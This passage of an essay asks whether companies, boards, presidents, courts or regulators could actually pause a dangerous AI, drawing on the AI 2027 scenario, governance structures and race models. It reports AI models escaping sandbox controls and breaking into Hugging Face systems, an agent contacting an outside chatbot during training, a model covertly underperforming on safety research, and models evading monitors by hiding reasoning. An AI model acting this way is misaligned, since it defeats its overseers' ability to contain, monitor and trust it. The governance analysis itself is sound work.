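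Agents that succeed 46 per cent of the time are also far from doing independent research. A project of five tasks in a row, each with that success rate and with nobody to catch failures, would succeed about 2 per cent of the time (0.46^5 ≈ 0.02). In practice people do catch failures, and OpenAI found that over half of its agents' successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks in the six months before September involved at least one human intervention. It also found that very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

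At Anthropic, "leading" a piece of work means doing most of it from a broad instruction while a human supervises. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), reports that Claude did none of the measured work with full autonomy. Claude studied how people did the tasks, and separate copies of Claude rated how automated the tasks were. This method is convenient for classifying thousands of tasks, but it is a poor one if anyone has reason to doubt the model.

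METR's figure comes closest to measuring speed. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives its 95 per cent interval as 1.5 to 2.8, and reports that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. That guess warrants some caution, because progress has sped up before for other reasons. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates an earlier acceleration of 90 per cent to April 2024, around the time developers turned to reasoning models.

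If AI progress runs at 1.9 times the old rate, a board that meets every three months must consider nearly six months' worth of progress, measured at the old rate, at each meeting. At Agent-4's pace, it would have to consider more than twelve years' worth. The two rates are not strictly comparable, because METR's 1.9 figure reflects growing compute as well as better software, but the gap is so wide that this hardly matters. AI research is not yet moving fast enough to make one ordinary board meeting decisive.

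### Why a modest speed-up may not stay modest

The current speed says less about the future than either side might like. A reader discussing a post by Kwa, a METR researcher, pointed out that if coding takes half of a researcher's time and nothing can substitute for the other half, even instant coding at most doubles output. In general, if AI does a share a of the work and does it s times as fast as a human, the overall speed-up is

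speed-up = 1 ÷ [(1 − a) + a ÷ s]

This is Amdahl's law, which engineers use to calculate how much speeding up one part of a computer speeds up the whole. Suppose AI is a hundred times as fast as a human at whatever it can do.

| Share of research that AI does | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|
| 26% | 1.3 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 9 times |
| 99% | 50 times |

Agent-4's multiplier of 50 would require AI to do 99 per cent of the work. Most of the acceleration comes as AI takes over the last tenth, so a developer could automate nearly everything and work only 9 times faster, then reach 50 times after a few more advances. The real jump might be smaller, because the formula assumes that research needs every kind of work in fixed proportions and leaves out shortages of compute.

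Sceptics and believers can both find support in the same figures. Sceptics argue that the remaining human work holds everything back. The Decoder reports that human code review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic, and OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more and more of its researchers' time. Believers point to a list of bottlenecks that is getting shorter. Bot Mutiny reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training, but that Anthropic's researchers told METR of "signs of life".

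OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Its earlier goal was an automated "research intern" by September 2026, and by its own measurements it met that goal. The intern carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The 2028 goal is harder because a researcher also has to choose the tasks. OpenAI plans for humans to supervise the automated researcher, so even if it arrives on time, how much it sped up research would depend on how much of the work the supervisors kept for themselves.

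The Decoder summarises three possible futures that Anthropic has described. Progress could stall, AI could make companies far more productive while humans keep choosing the direction, or AI could come to improve itself without humans. Anthropic places itself in the second. In that future, people at a developer have many chances to change course, so a single decisive vote is unlikely. In the third, they might have very few. We can't tell from the present figures whether the second future leads to the third.

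### Would anyone recognise the moment?

A committee can do little with a decisive moment it doesn't recognize. Developers try to address this by setting capability thresholds in advance, which trigger extra precautions when a model crosses them. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) shows how hard it can be to tell when that has happened. METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold for automated research.

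METR had access to a private version of the risk report and much other confidential data, yet the strongest judgment it would give was "plausible". Its review appeared sixteen weeks after the date of the models. That delay is tolerable at the current rate, which fit about seven months' worth of progress into those weeks, but Agent-4's pace would have fit in sixteen years' worth.

The public is in a worse position. METR states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep confidential information from other developers. A legislature that wanted to intervene at the right moment would have to rely on the company, or on the few outsiders the company had let in, to identify that moment. Whoever defines the threshold and judges whether a model has crossed it may therefore have more influence than the committee that meets afterwards.

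## Which real bodies could make the decision, and would it be carried out?

In AI 2027, a committee of company leaders and government officials decides by vote what happens to the model. In reality, at the end of 2026, these powers are divided. Executives run the training, directors can replace the executives, and governments can make some demands of both. OpenAI's board used this power in 2023 to dismiss the chief executive, but had to take him back within days. In 2026 the company twice decided to pause training, and the work stopped both times.

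### Who decides inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, divides the decision among three bodies. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees leadership's decision. An adviser who wanted to stop a training run would have to persuade the chief executive, Sam Altman, and his senior colleagues, or involve the board.

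The committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general published the conditions for not opposing the change. Under one condition, the committee can halt a model's release even if the company's own risk thresholds would permit it. Under another, the business's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not investors' returns, on safety and security matters.

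Few companies give a board committee that much power. But the condition is about halting releases, and Agent-4 did its damage inside the company. To stop a training run, the committee might have to argue that stopping it was a necessary safeguard, or ask the Foundation to replace the company's directors.

The framework also says that if a model reaches the highest level of danger, called Critical, OpenAI will "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. Fortune (2026) points out that this commitment is voluntary, although the EU AI Act requires frontier developers to adopt some policy of the kind. OpenAI writes the standard and judges when it has met it.

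### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold company stock, elects a majority of the company's board. On almost everything else, a single share carries 50.1 per cent of the vote. The seven co-founders hold that share through a company of their own, so they can outvote all the other shareholders combined. Fortune described this arrangement in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (October 2026), after Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public.

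Neither power can shut down a model directly. The trust would have to elect directors who wanted to stop, and those directors would have to instruct the chief executive or appoint a new one. That might take weeks even if everybody hurried. The trust's power doesn't expire, but it can be amended.

The founders' voting control matters mainly because it protects a decision to stop. Investors who lost money in a long pause could not outvote them. Each founder has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, which they can do without losing that control. It ends only when the number of founders in the holding company has stayed below three for 90 days. It also means that investors who wanted Anthropic to be more careful could not outvote the founders.

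If the trustees and founders agreed to stop, hardly anyone inside the company could overrule them. If they disagreed, the trustees would have the majority of the board, while the founders would probably have more influence over the staff. In a similar conflict at OpenAI in November 2023, the board fired Sam Altman as CEO, then reinstated him within days after most of the staff threatened to leave.

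### Five days in November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board removed Altman as chief executive and Greg Brockman, the company's president, as chairman. Four of the board's six members voted for this: Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. Altman and Brockman held the other two seats, so there would have been no majority if any one of the four had refused. Brockman resigned from the company the same day. The only reason the announcement gave for Altman's dismissal was that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board.

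OpenAI's directors had the legal right to fire Sam Altman because the non-profit's board controlled the business. Investors had no seats on the board. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, learned of the firing only minutes before the public did.

Over the weekend, investors and executives pressed for Altman's return. The directors instead appointed Emmett Shear, their second interim chief executive in three days. On Monday, Microsoft offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to join them. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to take the jobs unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board. D'Angelo was the only director who stayed on from the old one.

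The board's authority failed because it did not extend to the researchers or the computing that the company depended on. The researchers could have left and continued much of the same work at Microsoft, which supplied the computing and had a licence to the technology. Employees also stood to lose money if the company collapsed, because a planned sale of their shares, which valued it at about $86 billion, was unlikely to survive. The directors gave them little reason to accept that loss. They did not explain the accusation, had not prepared the staff or Microsoft for it, and had no lasting successor ready. If the directors had held out, they might have kept control of a company with almost no staff while its work continued at Microsoft.

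The OpenAI board's vote in November 2023 removed Sam Altman as chief executive but did not order a pause in development. The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the affair, and OpenAI's March 2024 summary of the review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to worries about safety or the pace of development. Staff who rebelled over the loss of a popular leader might accept a pause if they saw evidence that a model was dangerous. But a pause is harder to carry out than a dismissal, because hundreds of people must leave valuable equipment idle every day for as long as it lasts.

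### The two pauses of 2026

Management backed the orders to pause training in 2026, and this time the staff complied. The first pause followed an incident in July. During an internal test of hacking ability, OpenAI's models got past the controls that kept them off the internet. They broke into part of OpenAI's research systems and into those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news summary of OpenAI's safety measures, reports that most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. The security response began on 5 July, a day after an internal service that the models were misusing stopped working.

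On 7 August, OpenAI also determined that its next major model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for hacking. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives these two developments as the reasons for slowing down. The company paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, on the latest models it intended to release.

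| | First pause | Second pause |
|---|---|---|
| When | Two weeks, announced on 18 August | 20 September to 1 October |
| Trigger | The Hugging Face break-in and signs that Astra might be Critical | A research model gained limited internet access during training |
| What stopped | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Training and evaluation of the most capable models |
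| What stayed off at first | The largest planned reinforcement learning run and many other uses of Astra | Live internet access during frontier training |
| What changed | Stronger isolation, wider monitoring and a rule for unexplained alerts | Two independent barriers against the same fault |

OpenAI's August announcement does not identify the person or body that made the decision. The company reports that the decision caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimates that the new monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing as the inference it covers.

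OpenAI could plausibly have decided the other way, because its closest rival had just done so. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that, days earlier, Anthropic had published a 186-page risk report and argued that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary. The two companies had different models, and only OpenAI had the Hugging Face break-in to explain, but competent people looking at similar dangers still reached different conclusions within about a week.

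Under its new rule for alerts, OpenAI aims to alert its staff within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, the staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Doubt is therefore enough to stop a run, whereas the committee in AI 2027 needs a majority to stop Agent-4. However, the pause applies only to the run that raised the alert and lasts only until the staff are satisfied.

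In the second incident, on 20 September, an agent working on a search task in training found a way to send a question to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later. According to 日本時事新聞, the work stopped two and a half hours after the check began. If the August rule applied, the staff took about five times as long as it allowed.

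OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes a faster method, in which a central "Control Room" can stop the output of a model used in research within 35 seconds of an order. According to 日本時事新聞, the control acts on the system that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher's own program has no off switch. If the Control Room fails, frontier models in research also stop.

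This answers one of the doubts about a committee's power, because a misaligned AI would have little time to react to the order. But the 35 seconds begin when somebody gives the order, and in September people took hours to act. The control also cannot affect a copy that has already escaped to somebody else's computers. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that METR and another safety organisation, Redwood Research, found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system in October, after training had restarted.

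### Did the pauses affect later releases?

Astra went on sale less than four weeks after OpenAI announced the first pause. *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published on 1 September, confirmed that Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical level for hacking. It was on sale by 11 September, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). Demand was so heavy that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan, so by then a shortage of computing power was limiting access more visibly than any safety decision.

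OpenAI can say that its promise worked as intended, since the framework requires a halt until the company has specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI released Astra with stronger ones. A sceptic can reply that the most serious warning in the company's policy led to a two-week pause. Without the pause, Astra might have come out two weeks earlier or with weaker monitoring, but nobody outside the company can tell because there is no comparison case.

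A clearer delay came on 28 September, during the second pause, when OpenAI held back a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reports that OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in completing its tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. Beaumont does not attribute the delay to the pause, and Jain's reason would have applied even without it.

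The delay did not keep OpenAI from the frontier. On 17 November, seven weeks later, Epoch AI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was roughly level with Anthropic's best public model. The evidence therefore supports a delay of weeks to one release, probably caused by the safety review of the model itself.

Standing rules could have more influence than either pause. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day of the delay, argues that developers should have to document a frontier model's safety before continuing any reinforcement learning on it. Ideally the document would be a safety case, the kind of structured, evidence-based argument used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and admits that it can't yet make such arguments as rigorous for AI as they are in those industries. Even an imperfect requirement would turn one dramatic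 decision into a series of routine ones, each with somebody responsible for saying that the evidence is good enough.

### What the President could order

The slowdown ending of AI 2027 relies on the Defense Production Act, which the President uses to close the AI projects of OpenBrain's American rivals. Congress passed the act in 1950, during the Korean War, to make sure the armed forces got what they needed. It gives the President several useful powers, but none of them plainly allows him to stop a company from developing a product.

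The Defense Production Act lets the President require companies to accept contracts needed for national defence and to put them ahead of other work. It also lets the President allocate materials, services and facilities for defence, pay for extra production, and demand information. In a 2023 executive order, President Biden used the power to demand information to make developers report the results of safety tests on their most powerful models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

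The power to allocate facilities comes closest to a power to stop AI development. A government lawyer could argue that datacentres are facilities and that the President may assign them to defence work, which would leave a developer without the compute for its next training run. This would stretch the act, because its purpose is to get things made, not to prevent them from being made. The act also limits the use of these powers to control the general civilian market, and the powers lapse unless Congress periodically renews them.

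The act also does not allow the President to take over a developer. It once let the government requisition property, but Congress allowed that part to expire in 1953. On 8 April 1952, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a wartime strike, without using the act's requisition power. The owners sued, and on 2 June the Supreme Court ruled six to three that Truman had no authority to seize the mills.

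AI companies that went to court could cite that case, *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. But the steel companies took 55 days to win, and the government held the mills for nearly all of that time. In a takeoff as fast as AI 2027's, an unlawful presidential order that lasted eight weeks could change the outcome before a court struck it down.

Presidents can also apply pressure without giving an order. The government is a large customer, it controls exports, and executives come when the White House invites them. Beaumont reports that AI leaders were due to meet Trump the day after OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. A chief executive who already wanted to slow down might welcome a request from the President because it would make slowing down easier to explain to investors, but one who wanted to race could ask what legal authority the President had.

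### Courts and regulators

A court can stop a developer only if somebody sues and can point to a legal wrong. Cases take years, so a claimant would probably ask for a temporary order first. American federal courts generally require the claimant to show that the case is likely to succeed, that waiting would cause irreparable harm, and that an order would be fair to both sides and in the public interest. Human extinction would be irreparable, but the claimant would also have to show that it was likely. Specialists disagree about the evidence, and the defendant holds most of it. If the judge granted the order, it would have real force, because a company that ignored it would be in contempt of court.

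Regulators have more expertise but narrower powers. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It allows fines of up to $1 million per violation but gives no official the power to halt a training run. The EU AI Act goes further and lets the European Commission demand information, require a developer to reduce a serious risk, and restrict a model's availability in the European market or withdraw it. But the Commission would have little power over a developer that trained a model in America and used it only there.

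Both laws rely on documents that the companies write themselves. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company complies, while its Preparedness Framework still describes the company's own approach, including practices that go beyond what the law requires. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria and observe that new legislation increasingly treats such frameworks as a way of holding companies to account from outside. A regulator can then punish a developer for breaking its commitments, but the developer decides how much to commit to.

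The US government's AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, mainly advises and evaluates. A 2026 report by IFP, an American think tank, recommends that Congress give it at least $84 million a year and let it advise senior officials directly. IFP also proposes setting thresholds in advance for which kinds of automated AI research are dangerous enough to slow down. If a developer crossed one, the government would encourage it to move people and compute into safety research or into applying existing AI. Officials would then debate the thresholds before a crisis and have less to decide during it.

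### Would they know enough to choose well?

IFP judges that policymakers are poorly equipped to measure, understand or forecast the automation of AI research. Even a company's directors may learn of developments late. Toner said in a 2024 podcast interview, for example, that OpenAI's board had learned about the release of ChatGPT from Twitter. A body that depends on others for its evidence can make the wrong choice even if it has full authority and a loyal staff.

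How much an alarm should change its mind depends on how good the monitoring is. If p is the chance that the model is misaligned before any alarm, h the share of misaligned models that set one off, and f the share of safe models that do so by mistake, then

P(misaligned | alarm) = p × h ÷ [p × h + (1 − p) × f]

Suppose that the prior chance of misalignment, p, is 50 per cent and the false-alarm rate, f, is 20 per cent. If monitors catch 80 per cent of misaligned models, the estimated chance that a model is misaligned rises to 80 per cent after an alarm and falls to 20 per cent if there is no alarm. If they catch only 30 per cent, it rises to 60 per cent after an alarm and falls to about 47 per cent without one. In the second case, the body knows hardly more than it would without the monitors.

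Bad monitoring also makes the decision itself less valuable. In the earlier illustration, a vote to slow down raised the chance of lasting human control by 0.34 if the AI was misaligned, and made little difference if it was not. Take a body that slows down only after an alarm. Compared with one that never slows down, it improves the chance of human control by

0.5 × 0.8 × 0.34 ≈ 0.14

with the better monitors, but only by 0.05 with the worse ones.

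Recent findings suggest that the monitors must improve quickly to remain as effective as they are now. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10 per cent of the graded items when OpenAI presented the work as safety research, and about 16 per cent when OpenAI presented it as improving capabilities. The older GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour.

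This looks like Agent-4's poor work on alignment, but the motive may be different. OpenAI linked the drop to the model's ethical doubts, though it did not find the exact cause. It thought an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors. Whatever the motive, a board that asks an AI to help investigate whether AI is safe may get a worse answer than the AI could have given, and nobody may notice.

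Reading a model's reasoning is one of the main ways to catch this. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. In tests where researchers told them to escape weak simulated enclosures, recent models more often got past a monitor that had access only to their actions. The institute concluded that other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told Fortune (2026) that the company knows models might learn to hide their intentions and has designed its training to make that less likely.

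A body's members also have to judge arguments, some of which may come from an AI. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Deciding whether to shut down a model is not much like giving to charity, and directors have more time and can ask someone to argue the other side. But they would be unwise to let the model under suspicion write their briefing, or to assume they would notice if the model had influenced the people who wrote it.

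A decision-making body can get evidence that has not passed only through the executives. METR and Redwood Research, for example, each published an independent report on the Hugging Face incident. Under OpenAI's disclosure policy, any employee can propose that the company publish an incident, and the Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements. Both arrangements still depend on someone noticing a problem.

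### Release it, keep it inside or stop training

Staff at the two leading companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, disagree about what the decision should be. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates and reports that many employees no longer believe their companies can safely release the strongest models they have built. These models are far more powerful than the public ones, and sources said they had been difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests.

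Some insiders think the problem has a technical solution. Others want the companies to stop training new models entirely. A middle proposal is for the companies to keep future frontier models for internal use and perhaps sell products based on them to businesses and scientists. Employees also told Mills that they feared executives would put profits before safety, and several thought their leaders no longer understood how serious the risks were.

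Keeping a model inside the company would prevent criminals from using it and give outsiders less chance to copy it. But it would not reduce the main danger in AI 2027, because OpenBrain never released Agent-4. The model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in was also internal. An Anthropic spokesperson also told Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and added that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. Anthropic had already delayed part of the training of a recent model to improve security. OpenAI's spokesperson said that its new safety requirements could slow releases.

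The dispute bears on who holds power as well as what they should do. In 2023, OpenAI's employees brought back a chief executive by threatening to leave. Employees who wanted training to stop could use the same threat against a chief executive, and it would be strongest if the people who run the training joined in. If only the most worried employees left, the company would lose some of the people most likely to object next time.

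## Would rivals cancel out one developer's decision to stop?

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 lasted about two weeks each, which gave competitors little time to catch up. A longer unilateral pause would give them more time. If one of them then built the same dangerous AI, the pause would have changed only who built it. Whether that happens depends on how far behind the competitors are, how fast they are moving, and whether the pause changes what they do.

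### How long a lead lasts

In August 2027 of the AI 2027 scenario, DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain. Kokotajlo and colleagues give OpenBrain a progress multiplier of 25 and DeepCent one of 10. If both rates are constant, OpenBrain's lead is worth

gap = 2 months × 25 = 50 months of progress at the pace of humans working alone

If OpenBrain halts, DeepCent covers those 50 months in five (50 ÷ 10). If DeepCent manages to work at OpenBrain's speed, it needs only two (50 ÷ 25). When the leader slows down without halting,

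time to catch up = gap ÷ (rival's multiplier − leader's new multiplier)

| Leader's multiplier after the decision | Rival works at 10 | Rival works at 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (a complete halt) | 5 months | 2 months |
| 5 | 10 months | 2.5 months |
| 10 | Never | 3.3 months |
| 20 | Never | 10 months |

OpenBrain could therefore cut its speed by 60 per cent without losing ground, provided DeepCent's multiplier stayed at 10. That is a strong assumption. DeepCent is slower mainly because it has half as much compute, but its multiplier should also rise as its models improve. In the slowdown ending, DeepCent catches up by December, about two months after the vote.

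The calculation also treats OpenBrain's past speed as constant. If its multiplier averaged only 15 over the previous two months, the gap is 30 months and DeepCent closes it in three months. A month later, OpenBrain's multiplier has reached 50, so the same calculation would give a much larger gap. The calculation also assumes that DeepCent has to do the work itself. If its spies stole OpenBrain's latest model, as they did in February, most of the gap would disappear at once.

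A developer whose pause is shorter than its lead over rivals can spend that time on safety work and still resume in first place. If the safety work takes longer than the lead, the developer must either resume with the work unfinished or let a rival go first.

### The gaps at the end of 2026

No developer now has a lead like OpenBrain's, at least among public models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. Two days later, Epoch AI reported that it had scored a record 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The previous record was 169, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so a five-point lead was roughly four months' progress. By 17 November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied with Fable 5.2.

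If Anthropic had stopped that week, a competitor would already have been level with it. The gap may be larger or smaller than the index suggests, because both companies have much stronger unreleased models and because a benchmark score is only a rough guide to how well a model does AI research. But outsiders have no good reason to think either company is far ahead.

The Chinese developers are a little further back. DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) put them a few months behind in July. *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (Hajdari, 2026) cites Stanford University's AI Index, in which the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7 per cent in March. A small difference in score can take a long time to close, so the estimate in months is more useful here.

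Many of the Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. Their developers could not withdraw the downloaded copies even if they later decided to stop. If an American company paused, several close competitors would remain, along with fairly capable models that nobody controls.

### Why a close race is dangerous

The standard model of such a race is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so

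score = capability − safety

The team with the highest score wins. Its AI succeeds with a probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing its own choice alone. When the teams know one another's capabilities, the most capable team wins, and its safety level is

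leader's safety = lead over the second team ÷ enmity

up to a maximum of 1. The lead here is a difference in capability, not a number of months. A leader that is 0.3 ahead of a bitter enemy takes 30 per cent of full precautions, and one that is 0.1 ahead takes 10 per cent. Halving the enmity doubles both figures.

When μ = 1, a team gains as much from dropping every precaution as from having the largest possible advantage in capability. In that case, the paper's formulas give the following chances of disaster.

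| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability, even its own | All teams know all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity between them make disaster more likely. The paper's most surprising result is that information about rivals' progress does too, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners on safety. Openness could therefore make a race more dangerous, although Armstrong and colleagues also point out that secrecy makes it harder to build trust and reach an agreement.

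The model can be extended to a unilateral pause. In the original, all the teams choose their level of precautions at once. Suppose instead that there are two teams with enmity 1, and that the leader, which is 0.1 ahead, can visibly commit to complete safety before the other team chooses. Without the commitment, the leader takes 10 per cent of full precautions and the chance of disaster is 90 per cent. With it, the second team no longer has to hurry and can win while taking almost 90 per cent of full precautions. The leader loses the race, but the chance of disaster falls to about 10 per cent.

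If there is also a third team, 0.1 behind the second, those two race each other when the leader drops back. The new front-runner takes 10 per cent of full precautions and the chance of disaster is 90 per cent again, so the leader's sacrifice achieves nothing. On this account, the number of close competitors matters more than whether there is any competitor. In late 2026, at least three companies in the United States alone are near the frontier.

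The model ends with the first powerful AI, so it leaves out any harm from the second or third. It also represents safety work only as something that slows development, but in practice some safety work improves the product, and a developer would do that work even in a close race.

### One actor is enough to go ahead

A pause might fail even without competition. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) show in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that one person can undo the restraint of others even when they all want what is best for everyone. In 1859 many landowners could have brought wild rabbits to Australia. Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, thought a few would do little harm and imported at most a couple of dozen. They multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

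In their model, N actors each estimate the value of some action, and each goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If the action is in fact harmful and each actor has a probability p of wrongly thinking it good, then

P(at least one goes ahead) = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose the errors in the estimates follow a normal distribution and the action is harmful by one standard deviation of that error. Then p, the chance that a given actor wrongly goes ahead, is about 16 per cent. The chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50 per cent with four actors and 82 per cent with ten. For ten actors to have a 90 per cent chance of all holding back, each could be wrong only about 1 per cent of the time.

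A similar problem affects joint action. If a treaty needs every country's signature, one country that wrongly thinks the treaty is a bad idea can block it, and the probability of this follows the same formula. The curse can therefore prevent a general halt in AI development in two ways, because one developer can mistakenly continue and one government can mistakenly refuse to join an agreement that would have stopped that developer.

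*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) applies the idea to AI, warning that the least cautious actor may determine the outcome. It cites a 2020 survey that found 72 projects to build artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most such projects could never afford a frontier training run, so N is much smaller than 72 here. The formula also assumes that each actor errs independently, but AI researchers read the same papers and move between the same companies. If either all the actors made the same mistake or none did, the chance of at least one going ahead would be 16 per cent, however many there were.

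Bostrom and colleagues suggest that anyone in this position should ask why nobody else has acted. In one version of their model, a lone actor should go ahead if it estimates that the action's value is above zero, but one of four actors should do so only if its estimate exceeds zero by at least one standard deviation of the estimate's error. A developer that finds that no one else is willing to continue would therefore have reason to reconsider. This helps only if the developer cares about the common good and not just about winning.

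### A chain or a prize

The economics paper *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) draws a related distinction between two rules under which a single contribution determines the total supply of a public good. Under a weakest-link rule, everyone gets the smallest amount that anyone provides. The paper's example is a low island where each inhabitant builds part of the sea wall, and the water comes in over the lowest part. Under a best-shot rule, everyone gets the largest amount that anyone provides, as when one laboratory's cure is enough for the world.

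If any one developer's AI could cause a catastrophe, the least careful developer limits how much a careful one can protect the world. But if a developer pauses, discovers how to make AI reliably safe and publishes the method, every other developer can use it. A unilateral pause can therefore achieve a lot even if nobody else pauses. The others still have to adopt the method, which they may not do if it slows them down.

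The island example leaves out an option that Brooks points out in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*. An islander could build a wall around his own land, which would cost more but keep it dry whatever his neighbour did. Similarly, if countries could defend themselves well against a rival's misaligned AI, one reckless developer would no longer be enough to cause a disaster for everyone. Such a defence is much more plausible against an AI that hacks computers than against one that can outwit every government at once.

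Whether rivals would join a pause depends on what they would gain by refusing. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by continuing, whatever the other does. Brooks reproduces a simple weakest-link game with different payoffs, adapted here to a pause.

| | The other side holds back | The other side continues |
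|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 1 | −1 |
| Continue | 0 | 0 |

Here a player does best to make the same choice as the other side, whether that is holding back or continuing. Holding back is worthwhile when the chance that the other side will also hold back is above 50 per cent. It becomes harder to justify with more players. If there are seven others and each has a 90 per cent chance of holding back, the chance that all of them will is only 48 per cent (0.9^7 ≈ 0.48), so a player who trusts each of them fairly well still does better to continue.

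The right choice of game depends largely on what leaders believe about winning. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) observes that the case for racing assumes that AI would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage and that somebody else is racing. A government would be tempted to continue while others stopped if it expected the winner to control its AI, but would see nothing to gain from continuing if it expected the winner to lose control. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. RAND is less hopeful and suggests, based on its own model, that incentives will favour acceleration until countries have ways to coordinate that rest on a shared understanding of the risks.

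### Could one actor hold the others back?

A developer with a large enough lead could avoid most of these problems. A developer two years ahead, for example, could stop for a year and still be first. No company has such a lead, but a government might create a developer that does by merging its country's developers, as the President does in AI 2027's slowdown ending. After a merger, only foreign competitors would remain.

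If the leader slows down publicly, it might also persuade others to follow, which would increase the effect of its decision. For AI 2040, Lifland estimated the chance of avoiding a misaligned takeover at 25 per cent in a race, 40 per cent if the leading company slows down alone and 72 per cent under a verified deal. Suppose a deal has no chance unless one company slows down, and a 20 per cent chance if it does. Then the chance of avoiding a takeover if the company slows down would be 0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.72 ≈ 0.46, and D would be 0.21 instead of 0.15.

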